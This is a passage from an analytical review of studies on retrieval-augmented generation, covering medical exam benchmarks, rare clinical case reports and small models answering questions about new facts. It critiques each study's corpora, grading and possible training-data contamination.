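These results conflict with the 2024 ones much less than the comparison with 18% suggests. The multiple-choice questions come from MedQA, MedMCQA and MMLU, the same exams on which MedRAG had added little. Using only five passages may explain some of the losses, since retrieval had hurt GPT-3.5 in that range. In a smaller test with more passages, Llama 70B and Qwen 7B did best with at least 25, but Mistral 7B got worse with more than three.

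Averaged over the five models, accuracy was 82.8% with no passages, 80.6% with passages from Yahoo Answers and 80.1% with passages from PubMed. Yahoo Answers, a general website, probably contains fewer of the facts needed for a licensing exam than PubMed does, yet accuracy was about the same with either. The models were probably answering mostly from memory and being distracted by both kinds of passage.

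Some of the closed-book scores look too high. Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.8% on MedMCQA, 11 points above GPT-4's score in 2024, and 83.8% on MedQA, about the same as GPT-4. *Locally-deployed vs. cloud-based AI in healthcare* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 55.0% on MedQA for a reasoning model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, though compressing the model may have lowered its accuracy. Different prompts or grading could explain part of the gap. The models may also have seen these public questions in training, which would leave retrieval little room to help and make the results a poor guide to performance on new questions.

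The other seven sets ask for written answers, which Nourbakhsh and colleagues scored mainly with ROUGE-L. It measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer in the same order. The best corpus for each model raised its average by at most 1.2 points out of 100. But ROUGE-L could easily miss a real gain from retrieval, because it gives low scores to correct answers in different words and barely distinguishes strong models from weak ones. Without retrieval, Qwen 72B scored 13.6, the same as Mistral 7B, although it was ten points better on the exams.

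The largest improvement was on BioASQ, where passages from PubMed raised the five models' scores by 2 to 7 points. As in 2024, retrieval helped most when the questions came from the literature in the corpus.

### Passages with the answer and passages without it

Nourbakhsh and colleagues argue that the main bottleneck is the models' limited ability to use evidence. To test this, they used four retrievers to search PubMed for the answers to PubMedQA questions and had a language model judge whether the retrieved text was sufficient. They kept 100 questions for which all four retrievers had found enough evidence. In a second test, they mixed 20 unrelated documents into the same evidence. The table shows the results with BM25.

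| Model | Closed-book | Sufficient passages | With 20 unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 51% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41% | 38% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 58% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 66% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38% | 35% | 25% |

With only 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of about ten points. Qwen 72B's small drop with sufficient passages could therefore be chance, but Llama 70B's 25-point gain and 40-point fall are too large to be explained by chance.

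Qwen's lack of improvement is hard to reconcile with another test of the same question set. In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026) gave five Gemma models the exact abstract behind each of 1,000 PubMedQA questions. When the models answered directly, accuracy rose from 43.3% to 74.7% for MedGemma 27B, which has extra medical training, and from 40.2% to 58.5% for the smallest model, which has 1 billion parameters. A 72-billion-parameter model is very unlikely to be worse at reading an abstract than a 1-billion-parameter one, so Qwen's 35% probably reflects the prompt, the answer format or the passages.

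The judge may have accepted passages that lacked the answer, so some cases where the model seemed to ignore a useful passage may really have been cases where retrieval didn't find one. Language models are not reliable at this kind of judgement. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o's choices of relevant medical passages matched those of medical students poorly, with an F1 score of 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

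The test with unrelated documents also added more distracting text than the "small amounts of distracting context" Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe. With five retrieved passages, the 20 added documents would outnumber the useful passages by at least four to one. MedRAG's prompts also contained many distractors, yet GPT-3.5 and Mixtral both scored over 67% on PubMedQA with 32 passages.

Across five models and four retrievers, 17 of the 20 scores with unrelated documents were below the 33% expected from guessing. Ignoring the evidence would not normally push a model below chance. The models may have switched to answering "maybe", which would score badly if it was rarely the right answer, or written replies that the grader could not read. The unrelated documents clearly did harm, but a 40-point loss is not a good estimate of how much harm they would do in an ordinary search.

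Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula's results show that models can use the right abstract when it appears without competing passages, but that too much reasoning can undo some of the benefit. With the abstract, MedGemma 27B scored 77.4% after ordinary step-by-step reasoning but 70.1% when the prompts forced it to write at least 1,024 tokens. On MIRAGE, which consists mostly of exam questions, the same forced reasoning without any passages raised its score from 59.9% to 80.1%. Much of its shortfall on those questions evidently came from reasoning too briefly about information it had already learned.

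### Medical staff check the passages

Kim and colleagues had human judges assess retrieval separately from the use of the retrieved passages. They used 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of US medical licensing exams, and derived 1,924 facts that adequate answers needed to include. A dense retriever trained on PubMed searches fetched 16 passages per question from MedRAG's four sources and a set of clinical guidelines.

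Nine medical students compared the passages with the needed facts and checked which passages GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B cited. Nine residents and clinical fellows then judged the answers without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval.

Only 21.8% of the passages supported any needed fact, and 31% of questions got no relevant passage. The 16 passages supported 53.6% of the needed facts for patients' questions but only 27.8% for exam-style questions. In the formula for chains of facts, that puts c · r for exam questions at about 0.28, a severe limit before the model has read anything. The study doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from gaps in the corpus.

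Similarity search can also return text on an unrelated subject. When a patient asked whether poison ivy was contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

The models also failed to cite most of the relevant passages they received. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of them and Llama 27.4%, and more than half of the retrieved passages that each model cited were irrelevant. Citations are an imperfect measure of use, since a model can draw on a passage without citing it. But the share of answers with no factual errors also fell, from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama.

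Kim and colleagues then scored how completely the answers covered the needed facts, depending on what had happened to the evidence.

| Evidence for the fact | GPT-4o, closed-book | GPT-4o, retrieval | Llama 8B, closed-book | Llama 8B, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found and cited | 63.7% | 66.8% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| Found but not cited | 63.2% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| Not found | 58.1% | 56.4% | 46.7% | 39.4% |

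Llama's largest loss was on facts that the search had missed. It often included these facts when answering from memory but left them out when given other text. The search missed about 59% of the needed facts, so this loss outweighed the gains on the facts it found. Failing to find facts was therefore at least as serious a problem as failing to use them, contrary to Nourbakhsh and colleagues' conclusion.

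To improve the search, Kim and colleagues had each model first answer the question from memory, then used its reasoning as the query. If the model works out the diagnosis, the query contains the missing bridge entity. They also trained a filter on the students' judgements to remove irrelevant passages. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, compared with the same model without retrieval. The cases come from the Clinical Challenges in the JAMA medical journals.

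| Model | Five question sets, ordinary retrieval | Five question sets, improved retrieval | JAMA cases, ordinary retrieval | JAMA cases, improved retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The improvements helped every model, but GPT-5.4 still did slightly worse with retrieval than without it. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested no frontier models, but this result fits the finding that GPT-5.4 did not improve significantly on fusion questions. Even with the better search, retrieving from Wikipedia alone worked poorly and lowered accuracy on the JAMA cases.

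A search based on the model's own reasoning can fail when that reasoning is wrong. In one case, the model suspected that a child had parvovirus B19, so the search returned evidence about that virus and nothing on ehrlichiosis, the correct diagnosis. The system had followed the wrong bridge entity, much as another system did with the publisher of *The North Star*.

Exams rarely test the information that doctors most need to look up, such as a new guideline, a hospital's own protocol or the details of a rare case. Retrieval can also help readers check an answer. Gilson, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation*, found that on questions about eye health, retrieval raised the share of GPT-3.5's references that were real and correctly cited from 20.6% to 54.5%. But health professionals rated the answers slightly less accurate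 with retrieval (3.23 out of 5) than without it (3.52).

### Medical training compared with retrieval

Further training on medical material can also supply missing knowledge. Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, compared Gemma 3 4B with MedGemma 4B, its medically trained version, on 1,273 MedQA questions. Each model answered with and without three passages from the explanations that accompany MedMCQA questions.

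Medical training raised accuracy by 6.8 points, to 53.3%. Retrieval raised Gemma's score by 0.9 points and lowered MedGemma's by 1.9, but neither change was statistically significant. The data are consistent with a true gain of about three points for Gemma. A different corpus might have done better, since explanations written for one country's exams may not cover another's.

Retrieval corrected 156 of Gemma's wrong answers but made 145 of its right answers wrong, so the net effect was small even though many answers changed. Any change to a prompt will flip some answers, but if the passages caused many of these changes, better filtering could preserve more of the corrections.

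The 2024 results follow the same pattern. Without retrieval, Meditron 70B, a version of Llama 2 with further medical training, scored 5.2 points higher than Llama 2 on exams. Adding MedRAG's passages lowered Llama 2's exam average by 1.8 points.

Retrieval helps more than medical training on PubMedQA. In Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula's tests of the 4B models, medical training raised the direct-answer score from 24.2% to 33.4%, while giving the original model the right abstract raised it to 60.3%. Training can teach a model general medicine, but it doesn't reliably teach the result of a particular study.

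Some of the gain from medical training on MedQA may also come from familiarity with the style of US exams. On questions from 2022 Israeli specialist exams, which models are less likely to have seen, MedGemma 4B beat the original model by only 1.6 points when both answered directly, well within the margin of error. With longer reasoning, the original model scored 52.5% and MedGemma 43.2%.

### Textbooks for DeepSeek-R1 and guidelines for cardiology

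He and colleagues gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 passages from the 18 textbooks that MedQA's creators had collected to accompany their questions. Its accuracy on 1,000 questions fell from 89.5% to 85.6%, a loss of 3.9 points (the paper's figure of 4.36% is the relative reduction). Accuracy did not change significantly for OpenAI's o3-mini or the small DeepSeek model built on Llama.

DeepSeek-R1's median response time also fell from 26.5 to 12.5 seconds with the textbooks, while the other two models slowed down. DeepSeek-R1 may have reasoned less when it had passages to rely on, which could have lowered its accuracy even if the passages weren't misleading.

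Retrieval was more successful in *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* (Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models on 449 cardiology board questions, with a corpus of 123 guideline and textbook documents. Every model improved, nine of them significantly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 76.6% to 86.0%, and GPT-4o rose from 80.9% to 84.9%, which was not a significant gain. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model, gained only 1.2 points. Llama 3.1 8B gained 32.6 points, but part of this came from correcting its bias towards option A.

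*MRAG* (2026), a benchmark of medical tasks in English and Chinese, also reports gains from retrieval on all its tasks and finds that larger models benefit more. The pattern of shrinking gains on licensing exams therefore doesn't hold for medicine in general.

Several features of the cardiology test could explain its better results. The corpus covered a single specialty and included its guidelines, the models rewrote the search queries themselves, and the questions were behind a paywall, so the models had probably not seen them in training. Tarabanis and colleagues did not vary these features separately, so it is unclear from their results how much the choice of corpus contributed.

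## Rare clinical cases that guidelines do not cover

Retrieval added little on medical exams, which mostly test established knowledge. Some patients fall outside that knowledge because their condition is very rare or a complication rules out the standard treatments. Their doctors may look for a case report, a published account of how other doctors treated one unusual patient. *When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned such reports into OGCaReBench, 639 questions that require written answers. Retrieval helped every model tested. GPT-5.2, the strongest, scored 56.0% closed-book, 82.2% with five retrieved reports and 89.8% with the right report in its prompt (the oracle condition).

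The design favours retrieval in two ways. The corpus contains the report behind every question, and the reference answer is whatever the doctors in that report did next, even if other doctors might reasonably have done something else.

### Turning a report into a question

Lee and colleagues collected 53,617 open-access case reports from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. To find cases that were still rare, they excluded reports cited by more than three articles, or by more than one article that was not a case report. They then randomly sampled 1,500 of the remaining reports.

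For each case, GPT-5.2 extracted a timeline of the patient's care, the reasons standard care was unsuitable, and the main novelty. It then wrote a question that described the patient up to the novel step and asked what to do next. The reference answer was the next step in the timeline.

One question is based on *Bleeding anorectal varices treated by a direct puncture approach* (Chatani, Seki and colleagues, 2022), which describes a woman in her 70s with severe bleeding from swollen veins around the rectum. The veins were too large for endoscopic treatment, and a blood clot and fluid in the abdomen ruled out the usual routes through the liver. The doctors instead reached the veins with a needle through an opening in the pelvis. The question lists the unsuitable options, and the reference answer is the needle route.

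A model must weigh several facts about the patient to answer, but the benchmark doesn't label hops, and a single report contains the whole answer. The retriever only has to match one patient's case to another's, without a second search for a bridge entity.

To make this matching harder, Claude Opus 4 reworded the questions, changed details such as the patient's age, and added irrelevant illnesses. Eight physicians then rated the questions and answers from 1 to 5, and the team kept those rated 4 or 5.

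Lee and colleagues write that they also excluded reports published in or before 2022. But the six source reports shown in the paper include one by Chatani and colleagues from February 2022 and *Use of the Stingray Re-Entry System in Two Complex Cases* (Galbraith, Del Rosario and Niazi, 2011). All six could have been in the newer models' training data, so the closed-book scores may partly reflect memorisation of the cases.

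### Finding the right report

The team tested 15 retrievers on the full corpus. They cut the reports and questions into chunks of up to 512 tokens and ranked each report by its best-matching chunks. The table shows how often four of the retrievers placed the right report among the first results.

| Retriever | First result | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large (dense, general-purpose) | 64.3% | 78.1% | 82.9% | 87.5% |
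| BMRetriever (dense, biomedical) | 60.6% | 72.9% | 76.5% | 82.2% |
| BM25 (sparse) | 56.0% | 68.7% | 72.6% | 79.3% |
| MedCPT (dense, biomedical) | 20.8% | 34.7% | 41.2% | 51.3% |

Biomedical training did not guarantee good retrieval. MedCPT was trained on PubMed search logs, where a typical query is probably much shorter than these questions, which average 481 tokens.

How the team split the text greatly affected retrieval accuracy. BGE-large ranked the right report first for 64.3% of questions when a new chunk began every 128 tokens, so that neighbouring chunks overlapped heavily. This fell to 50.5% without any overlap, and to 35.2% when the retriever saw only the first 512 tokens of each report and question.

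Reranking didn't improve on BGE-large, the best retriever. A reranker trained on PubMed left its top-10 results almost unchanged, and a general-purpose one pushed the right report out of the top 10 for more than a third of the questions where BGE-large had found it.

### How much of the gap retrieval closed

The next table gives each model's percentage score with reports retrieved by BGE-large. The last column shows the largest share of the gap between the closed-book and oracle scores that these reports closed. The last three models have extra medical training.

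| Model | Closed-book | 1 report | 3 reports | 5 reports | Oracle | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56.0 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 82.2 | 89.8 | 78% |
| o4-mini | 51.8 | 73.2 | 77.8 | 77.2 | 84.4 | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 51.2 | 71.0 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 84.4 | 69% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 48.2 | 71.0 | 76.1 | 76.7 | 86.7 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.6 | 71.8 | 74.3 | 76.7 | 86.5 | 75% |
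| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.9 | 69.2 | 69.5 | 72.6 | 82.5 | 74% |
| Llama 3-Med42 70B | 42.1 | 63.4 | 59.2 | – | 78.1 | 59% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 37.6 | 63.1 | 47.6 | – | 76.1 | 66% |
| MedGemma 27B | 37.1 | 63.4 | 64.0 | 59.8 | 78.7 | 65% |

When given a single report, the models closed a share of the gap close to the share of questions for which the retriever ranked the right report first. BGE-large ranked it first for 64% of questions, and the nine models closed between 59% and 66% of the gap. BM25 ranked it first for 56%, and the models closed an average of 56%. Most of the remaining gap therefore seems to come from retrieval failures. A wrong report apparently did little net harm.

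Extra reports brought in more right answers but also more distractors. If GPT-5.2 reached its oracle accuracy whenever the right report was among the five, and its closed-book accuracy otherwise, it would score

0.829 × 89.8 + 0.171 × 56.0 ≈ 84.0%

Its actual score was 82.2%, so the distractors cost it about two points at most. The same calculation predicts 71.6% for MedGemma, which scored only 59.8%. (It assumes that the questions with missed reports were no harder than the rest.)

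Lee and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the medical models to how much text each can accept. This explanation fits Med42 and OpenBioLLM, which accept about 8,000 tokens. Three reports of average length would fill that space before the question was added, so the drop from one report to three may reflect missing text more than poor use of the text. The explanation doesn't fit MedGemma, which accepts 128,000 tokens but still declined with five reports.

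On rare cases, strong models gained almost as much as weaker ones. Providing five reports raised GPT-5.2's score by 26 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by 28, whereas the strongest models had often gained nothing on exam questions. This is probably because the corpus held information that even GPT-5.2 lacked but could use when given it.

A real patient may have no close match in any corpus. If only half of the questions had a matching report, and unrelated reports did no harm, GPT-5.2's score with five reports would be about 69% instead of 82%. The team also didn't test retrieval from Wikipedia or a general web crawl, so the results don't show how much worse a general corpus would have been.

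### Errors with the right report in the prompt

GPT-5.2 still missed about 65 questions in the oracle condition, and MedGemma missed about 136. GPT-5.1 sorted each model's errors into five kinds, with some manual checks. The paper gives one example of each kind.

| Kind of error | Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Doing a different task, such as adding treatments | Arrange emergency angiography | Angiography with embolisation |
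| Dropping a qualification | Readmit the patient, give pembrolizumab and repeat the brain scan | Give pembrolizumab |
| Wrong level of detail | Partial jejunectomy | Conversion surgery |
| Not following the report | CT scan of the coronary arteries | Ultrasound inside the artery |
| Wrong stage of the procedure | Inflate a balloon to steady the catheter | Advance the guidewire |

The source reports show that some of these errors are debatable. In the first example, a man was bleeding from an artery in his chest wall. Lee and colleagues count embolisation (blocking the artery) as a later step that the report doesn't specify as the answer. But in *A case of late-onset bleeding from an intercostal artery pseudoaneurysm after hemostasis*, Shimizu, Suda and colleagues (2024) describe using angiography, a form of X-ray imaging, to find the leak and then blocking the artery in the same procedure.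 The question asked which intervention to pursue urgently, and imaging alone would not have stopped the bleeding.

The qualification that the model dropped comes from *Newly diagnosed AIDS patient with cerebellar JC virus* (Alvarez-Mulett, Sepkowitz and Sepkowitz, 2023). The patient's brain infection kept getting worse, and they gave him pembrolizumab, a drug that strengthens the immune response. The model named the drug but left out readmission and the repeat scan. A complete care plan would include both, but neither is a treatment, and the question asked for the "immediate therapeutic intervention". The benchmark's standard prompt also called for one best answer.

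The model's answer, "conversion surgery", has too little detail. The term comes from the title of the source report, *Conversion surgery for advanced jejunal adenocarcinoma with multiple peritoneal metastases* (Obayashi, Otsuka and colleagues, 2023), and means operating on a cancer that was originally unsuitable for surgery but has responded to chemotherapy. The reference answer is the specific operation, which removed part of the small intestine. The model's answer is less useful to a surgeon, but it describes the same plan.

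The other two examples are clearer failures to use the report. Nishio, Doi and colleagues (2024), in *Acute myocardial infarction following radiofrequency catheter ablation in a child*, had already performed the ultrasound that the model recommended as the next test. The question is also imperfect, because its wording leaves the cause of the blockage still uncertain, while Nishio and colleagues credit the ultrasound with revealing it. In the last example, the model skipped a step. Galbraith and colleagues inflated the balloon before advancing the guidewire into the artery.

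In three of the five examples, the model recommended the main treatment that the doctors gave. Lee and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples can't show what proportion of all errors is debatable.

The automatic grading is another reason for caution. Physicians agreed with 93 of 100 of the grader's verdicts, which is good enough for comparing scores of 56% and 82%. But GPT-5.2's oracle error rate is only 10.2%, so a few points of grading error could account for much of it. The grader also had instructions to mark an answer wrong when unsure. GPT-5.2 was both the grader and the writer of the questions, so it may have graded its own answers too leniently.

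### Frontier models and medical models

The most common error for frontier models was doing a different task from the one they were given, which accounted for more than 40% of the errors made by GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and both Claude models. These models tended to combine several interventions or add later ones, and the angiography example suggests that some of these additions were medically sound.

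The medical models more often failed to extract or use the answer in the report. These failures made up 35.3% of MedGemma's primary errors and 28.6% of Med42's. The percentages are shares of larger error totals and correspond to about 48 questions (7.5% of the benchmark) for MedGemma and about 40 (6.3%) for Med42. OpenBioLLM more often dropped qualifications or answered at the wrong level of detail.

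Despite their medical training, all three models scored below every general-purpose model both closed-book and in the oracle condition. GPT-5.2 with five retrieved reports beat even the best medical model given the right report. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the medical models were prompted to answer in at most 100 words without any analysis, while the general-purpose models had no such limits in their prompt. Llama 3.3 70B, which is probably closer in size to Med42 and OpenBioLLM than the frontier models are, beat those two by only 3 to 7 points closed-book and 4 to 6 in the oracle condition.

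### One case as the answer key

A case report is weak evidence that a treatment works. Nissen and Wynn (2014), in *The clinical case report*, explain that a single uncontrolled case can't establish cause and effect or support conclusions about other patients. Successes are also more likely to be published. Nissen and Wynn cite a study that found only 5% of case reports in *The Lancet* described treatment failures. *Evidence for the Efficacy and Safety of Tigecycline* (2026), a review of an antibiotic for preterm infants, raises the same concern about the two single-case reports it found. For some rare conditions, however, there are too few patients for a trial, and case reports may be the best evidence available.

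Alvarez-Mulett and colleagues gave pembrolizumab as a last resort, but their patient continued to decline and went to a hospice. In *Prolonged survival in HIV-associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy treated with Pembrolizumab* (2025), three of four patients with the same infection improved after receiving the drug, and the fourth died. A doctor could reasonably decide either way, so a model that read the first report and advised against the drug may be exercising good judgement, even though the grader would mark it wrong.

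None of the published examples shows a model rejecting a treatment because the evidence was weak, so it isn't clear how often this happens. The same problem could also inflate the gain from retrieval. When several next steps are reasonable, a closed-book model may pick a different one from the doctors in the report and be marked wrong. With retrieval, the report in its prompt gives the doctors' choice. Some of GPT-5.2's 26-point gain may come from closer agreement with one document rather than better medical advice.

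Lee and colleagues partly answer this objection in their instructions to the physicians who checked the questions. The benchmark simulates a doctor looking up a precedent, and the doctor decides whether to follow it. The physicians also had to confirm that each reference answer was among the most reasonable options. The team acknowledges that some questions may still have other valid answers. It could add that many questions include the reasons the standard treatments are unsuitable, which leaves fewer alternatives.

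This is a good defence of the reference answers, but it doesn't justify marking every other answer wrong. The physicians saw each reference answer when they rated it, so their approval doesn't show they would have chosen it themselves. The questions also ask what should happen to the patient, rather than what doctors did in an earlier case. A fairer test of retrieval would ask what the doctors in the closest published case did and how their patient fared. Specialists could separately judge whether the model's recommendation was sound, without seeing the reference answer.

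## Small models and facts they were never trained on

Case reports raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 70B by more than 25 points on rare medical cases. But many people who want retrieval would rather run a much smaller model, which is cheaper and lets them keep private documents on their own machine. Two studies from early 2026 reach almost opposite conclusions about whether models with about 7 billion parameters can use facts they were never trained on.

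*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about events after their training. Retrieval raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 27.6% to 65.4%. Pandey gave Qwen2.5 7B passages containing the answers to questions it could not answer alone, and it still got only 14.6% of those questions right. Adding passages also caused it to fail 41.6% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

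Most of this disagreement probably comes from differences between the two studies' tests. Yang and colleagues' questions needed only one good passage, while many of Pandey's passages probably contained the answer by chance, without supporting it.

### Questions about events in 2024

Yang and colleagues split Wikipedia's descriptions of 2024 events in the United States into 200-token chunks. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote two multi-hop questions per chunk, with four answer options per question. This produced over 10,000 questions.

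The team then compared three ways of supplying the facts. For retrieval, a dense retriever searched the same event descriptions, and a reranker chose four passages of up to 1,000 tokens. For text training, the models trained further on the descriptions. For question training, the models trained on DeepSeek's questions and answers and were tested on GPT-4's questions. With the last two methods, the models received no passages during the test.

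| Model | Closed-book | Retrieval | Text training | Question training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 65.4% | 32.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 67.2% | 32.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 75.3% | 39.2% | 88.4% |

The closed-book scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the models lacked most of these facts. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4. By that calculation, Mistral could answer 3% of the questions from memory, 54% with retrieval, 9% after text training and 75% after question training.

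The questions are easier for a retriever than one would expect of multi-hop questions, because one successful search is enough. Each question came from a single 200-token chunk, and neighbouring passages in the search corpus overlapped by 300 tokens, so at least one passage should contain the whole chunk. In the formula for chains of facts, H is effectively 1 for the retriever, whereas the K-17 question needs two separate documents.

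### Science questions with a matching corpus

Yang and colleagues also used QASC, a set of eight-option science questions that require combining facts. It comes with its own corpus of about 17 million science sentences. The table averages the scores over seven fields, from physics to environmental science.

| Model | Closed-book | Retrieval | Text training | Question training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
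| Mistral 7B | 35% | 61% | 36% | 80% |
| Llama 2 7B | 36% | 63% | 37% | 81% |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 41% | 74% | 42% | 86% |

Retrieval added 26 to 33 points, far more than general corpora usually added on science exams. The gain was similar in every field. In chemistry, for example, Mistral rose from 34.5% to 62.3%. The corpus was made for these questions, so its coverage should be very high, and a chemist searching Wikipedia could not expect the same benefit.

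Some of the gain may also come from the prompt. The paper describes three worked examples in the retrieval prompt but doesn't mention any in the closed-book one. Examples could help a model with the format of QASC questions, but they are very unlikely to supply facts about events in 2024.

### Training on new facts

Models trained on questions scored highest on both sets, but this doesn't show that such training is the best way to add knowledge. On the 2024 events, the training and test questions came from the same chunks, so a training question could contain the answer to a test question. The models could also have learned how a language model tends to phrase the correct option. Testing them on events left out of the training questions would have shown how much these advantages raised their scores.

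Text training was unlikely to succeed. The team used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights, here about 0.1% of the model's size. They split the event articles into 1,000-token chunks, starting a new one every 800 tokens, but their general settings cut every training sequence to 300 tokens. If that limit applied here, the models were trained on at most about 60% of a long article.

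 For the longest articles, the share would fall to 300 tokens in every 800, or about 38%.

Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, made a fairer comparison with 75 invented news items and 375 questions about their consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and to answer a question about it, a model must work out that the addiplication of 3 and 4 is 28. Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters did well when the item was in the prompt but poorly after training on its text alone. The two smallest models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, struggled even when the item was in the prompt.

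Models closed much of the gap by writing their own questions about each news item, answering them with the item in view, and then training on the results. On mathematics and coding, the larger models did almost as well this way as with the item in the prompt. Questions and answers can therefore teach new facts even when they aren't written from the same material as the test questions. However, the models learned almost nothing when the training examples included the news item, probably because they could copy the answer from it.

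Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found a similar advantage for facts in the prompt. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on descriptions of fictional celebrities that always gave the name first, then asked it to pick the name that matched a description. It scored near zero after training but almost perfectly with the same descriptions in its prompt. The trained model came close to that level when its training data also included inferences that a model had drawn from the documents.

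These results favour retrieval for a laboratory with a few new papers, since training needs extra material to make each fact usable. The two methods can also be combined. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that encoding documents in a model's weights lost details needed for multi-hop questions, but helped when the model also had the text. Training beat retrieval in the medical comparison of 4-billion-parameter models, but that comparison tested exam knowledge, which the corpus may not have covered.

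### Known and unknown questions

Pandey tested small models on 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA. He first ran each model without passages and counted a question as known if the model's answer exactly matched a reference answer, and as unknown otherwise. Retrieval can only add correct answers on unknown questions and can only remove them on known ones, so this split measures separately the gains and losses that an overall score combines.

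The net change is

net = (share unknown × gain on unknown) − (share known × loss on known)

Qwen2.5 7B knew 18.5% of the answers. With passages from a dense retriever, it got 8.0% of the unknown questions right and lost 51.2% of the known ones:

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ −3.0 points

In the oracle condition, Pandey put a passage containing the answer first, and the balance became positive:

0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6 ≈ +4.2 points

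The table applies the same calculation to the three Qwen2.5 models. A fourth model, with 360 million parameters, got nothing right with passages.

| Model | Known | Unknown gained, retrieval | Known lost, retrieval | Net, retrieval | Unknown gained, oracle | Known lost, oracle | Net, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 9.0% | 4.6% | 64.0% | −1.6 | 10.0% | 57.0% | +4.0 |
| 3B | 13.6% | 6.2% | 53.6% | −1.9 | 12.8% | 45.6% | +4.9 |
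| 7B | 18.5% | 8.0% | 51.2% | −3.0 | 14.6% | 41.6% | +4.2 |

With the 7B model's rates, the formula also implies that ordinary retrieval helps only if the model answers less than 13.5% of the questions correctly without it. For oracle passages, the threshold is 26%. The same trade-off reduces the gains of large models, which answer more questions correctly on their own and so have more correct answers that retrieval can turn into wrong ones. On the 2024 events, the models answered almost no questions correctly without retrieval, so this rarely could happen.

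"Unknown" here means only that the model failed to give the exact answer under one prompt. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering lets models recall single facts they otherwise can't. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained models to reason about facts already stored in their weights, which raised closed-book scores by 4.2% on Natural Questions and 2.1% on HotpotQA. Some of Pandey's "unknown" answers may therefore have been in the model's weights.

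### Passages that contain the answer by chance

Pandey concludes that small models mainly struggle to use the passages they are given, and that better retrieval can't fix this. That conclusion depends on the oracle passages being useful, and there is good reason to doubt that many were.

His corpus held 500,000 passages, about 2% of English Wikipedia, yet it covered 75.6% of the questions, meaning that at least one passage contained the answer string. But a passage about a football club can contain "1997" or "Denmark" and be irrelevant to the question. Even a relevant passage may supply only one of the two hops needed for a HotpotQA question.

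The dense retriever placed a passage containing the answer string in its top 20 results for 38.2% of Natural Questions and 30.6% of HotpotQA questions, or 34.4% overall. For more than half of the covered questions, no passage with the answer was similar enough to the question to reach the top 20. The retriever may have missed some relevant passages, but many of those outside the top 20 probably contain the answer string by chance. If only the questions with a top-20 match had usable passages, an overall score of 14.6% would correspond to about 32% on those questions.

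Pandey found that dropping the lowest-scoring 15% of oracle passages changed the results by at most one point, but this is little reassurance if half of the passages were unsuitable.

Errors also mean something different when the passage doesn't support the answer. In 24% of the 7B model's oracle failures, it declined to answer, and in 61% its answer had no meaningful overlap with the passage. Pandey treats both as failures to use the text. But under the default prompt, the model was supposed to answer from the context, so declining was the right response whenever the context was irrelevant. Other errors were clearly the model's own. The 3B model described the Jutland Peninsula as a body of water and named the actor Liam Neeson as the director of *Schindler's List*.

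Exact-match scoring lowered the results further. One answer was marked wrong because it named Canberra as the capital of Australia but also said when it was selected. Counting such answers as correct would raise the 7B model's oracle score on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%. Exact-match scoring could also inflate the losses on known questions, because a model that gives a one-word answer from memory may write a full sentence when it has a passage to cite. The paper doesn't give a relaxed score for known questions.

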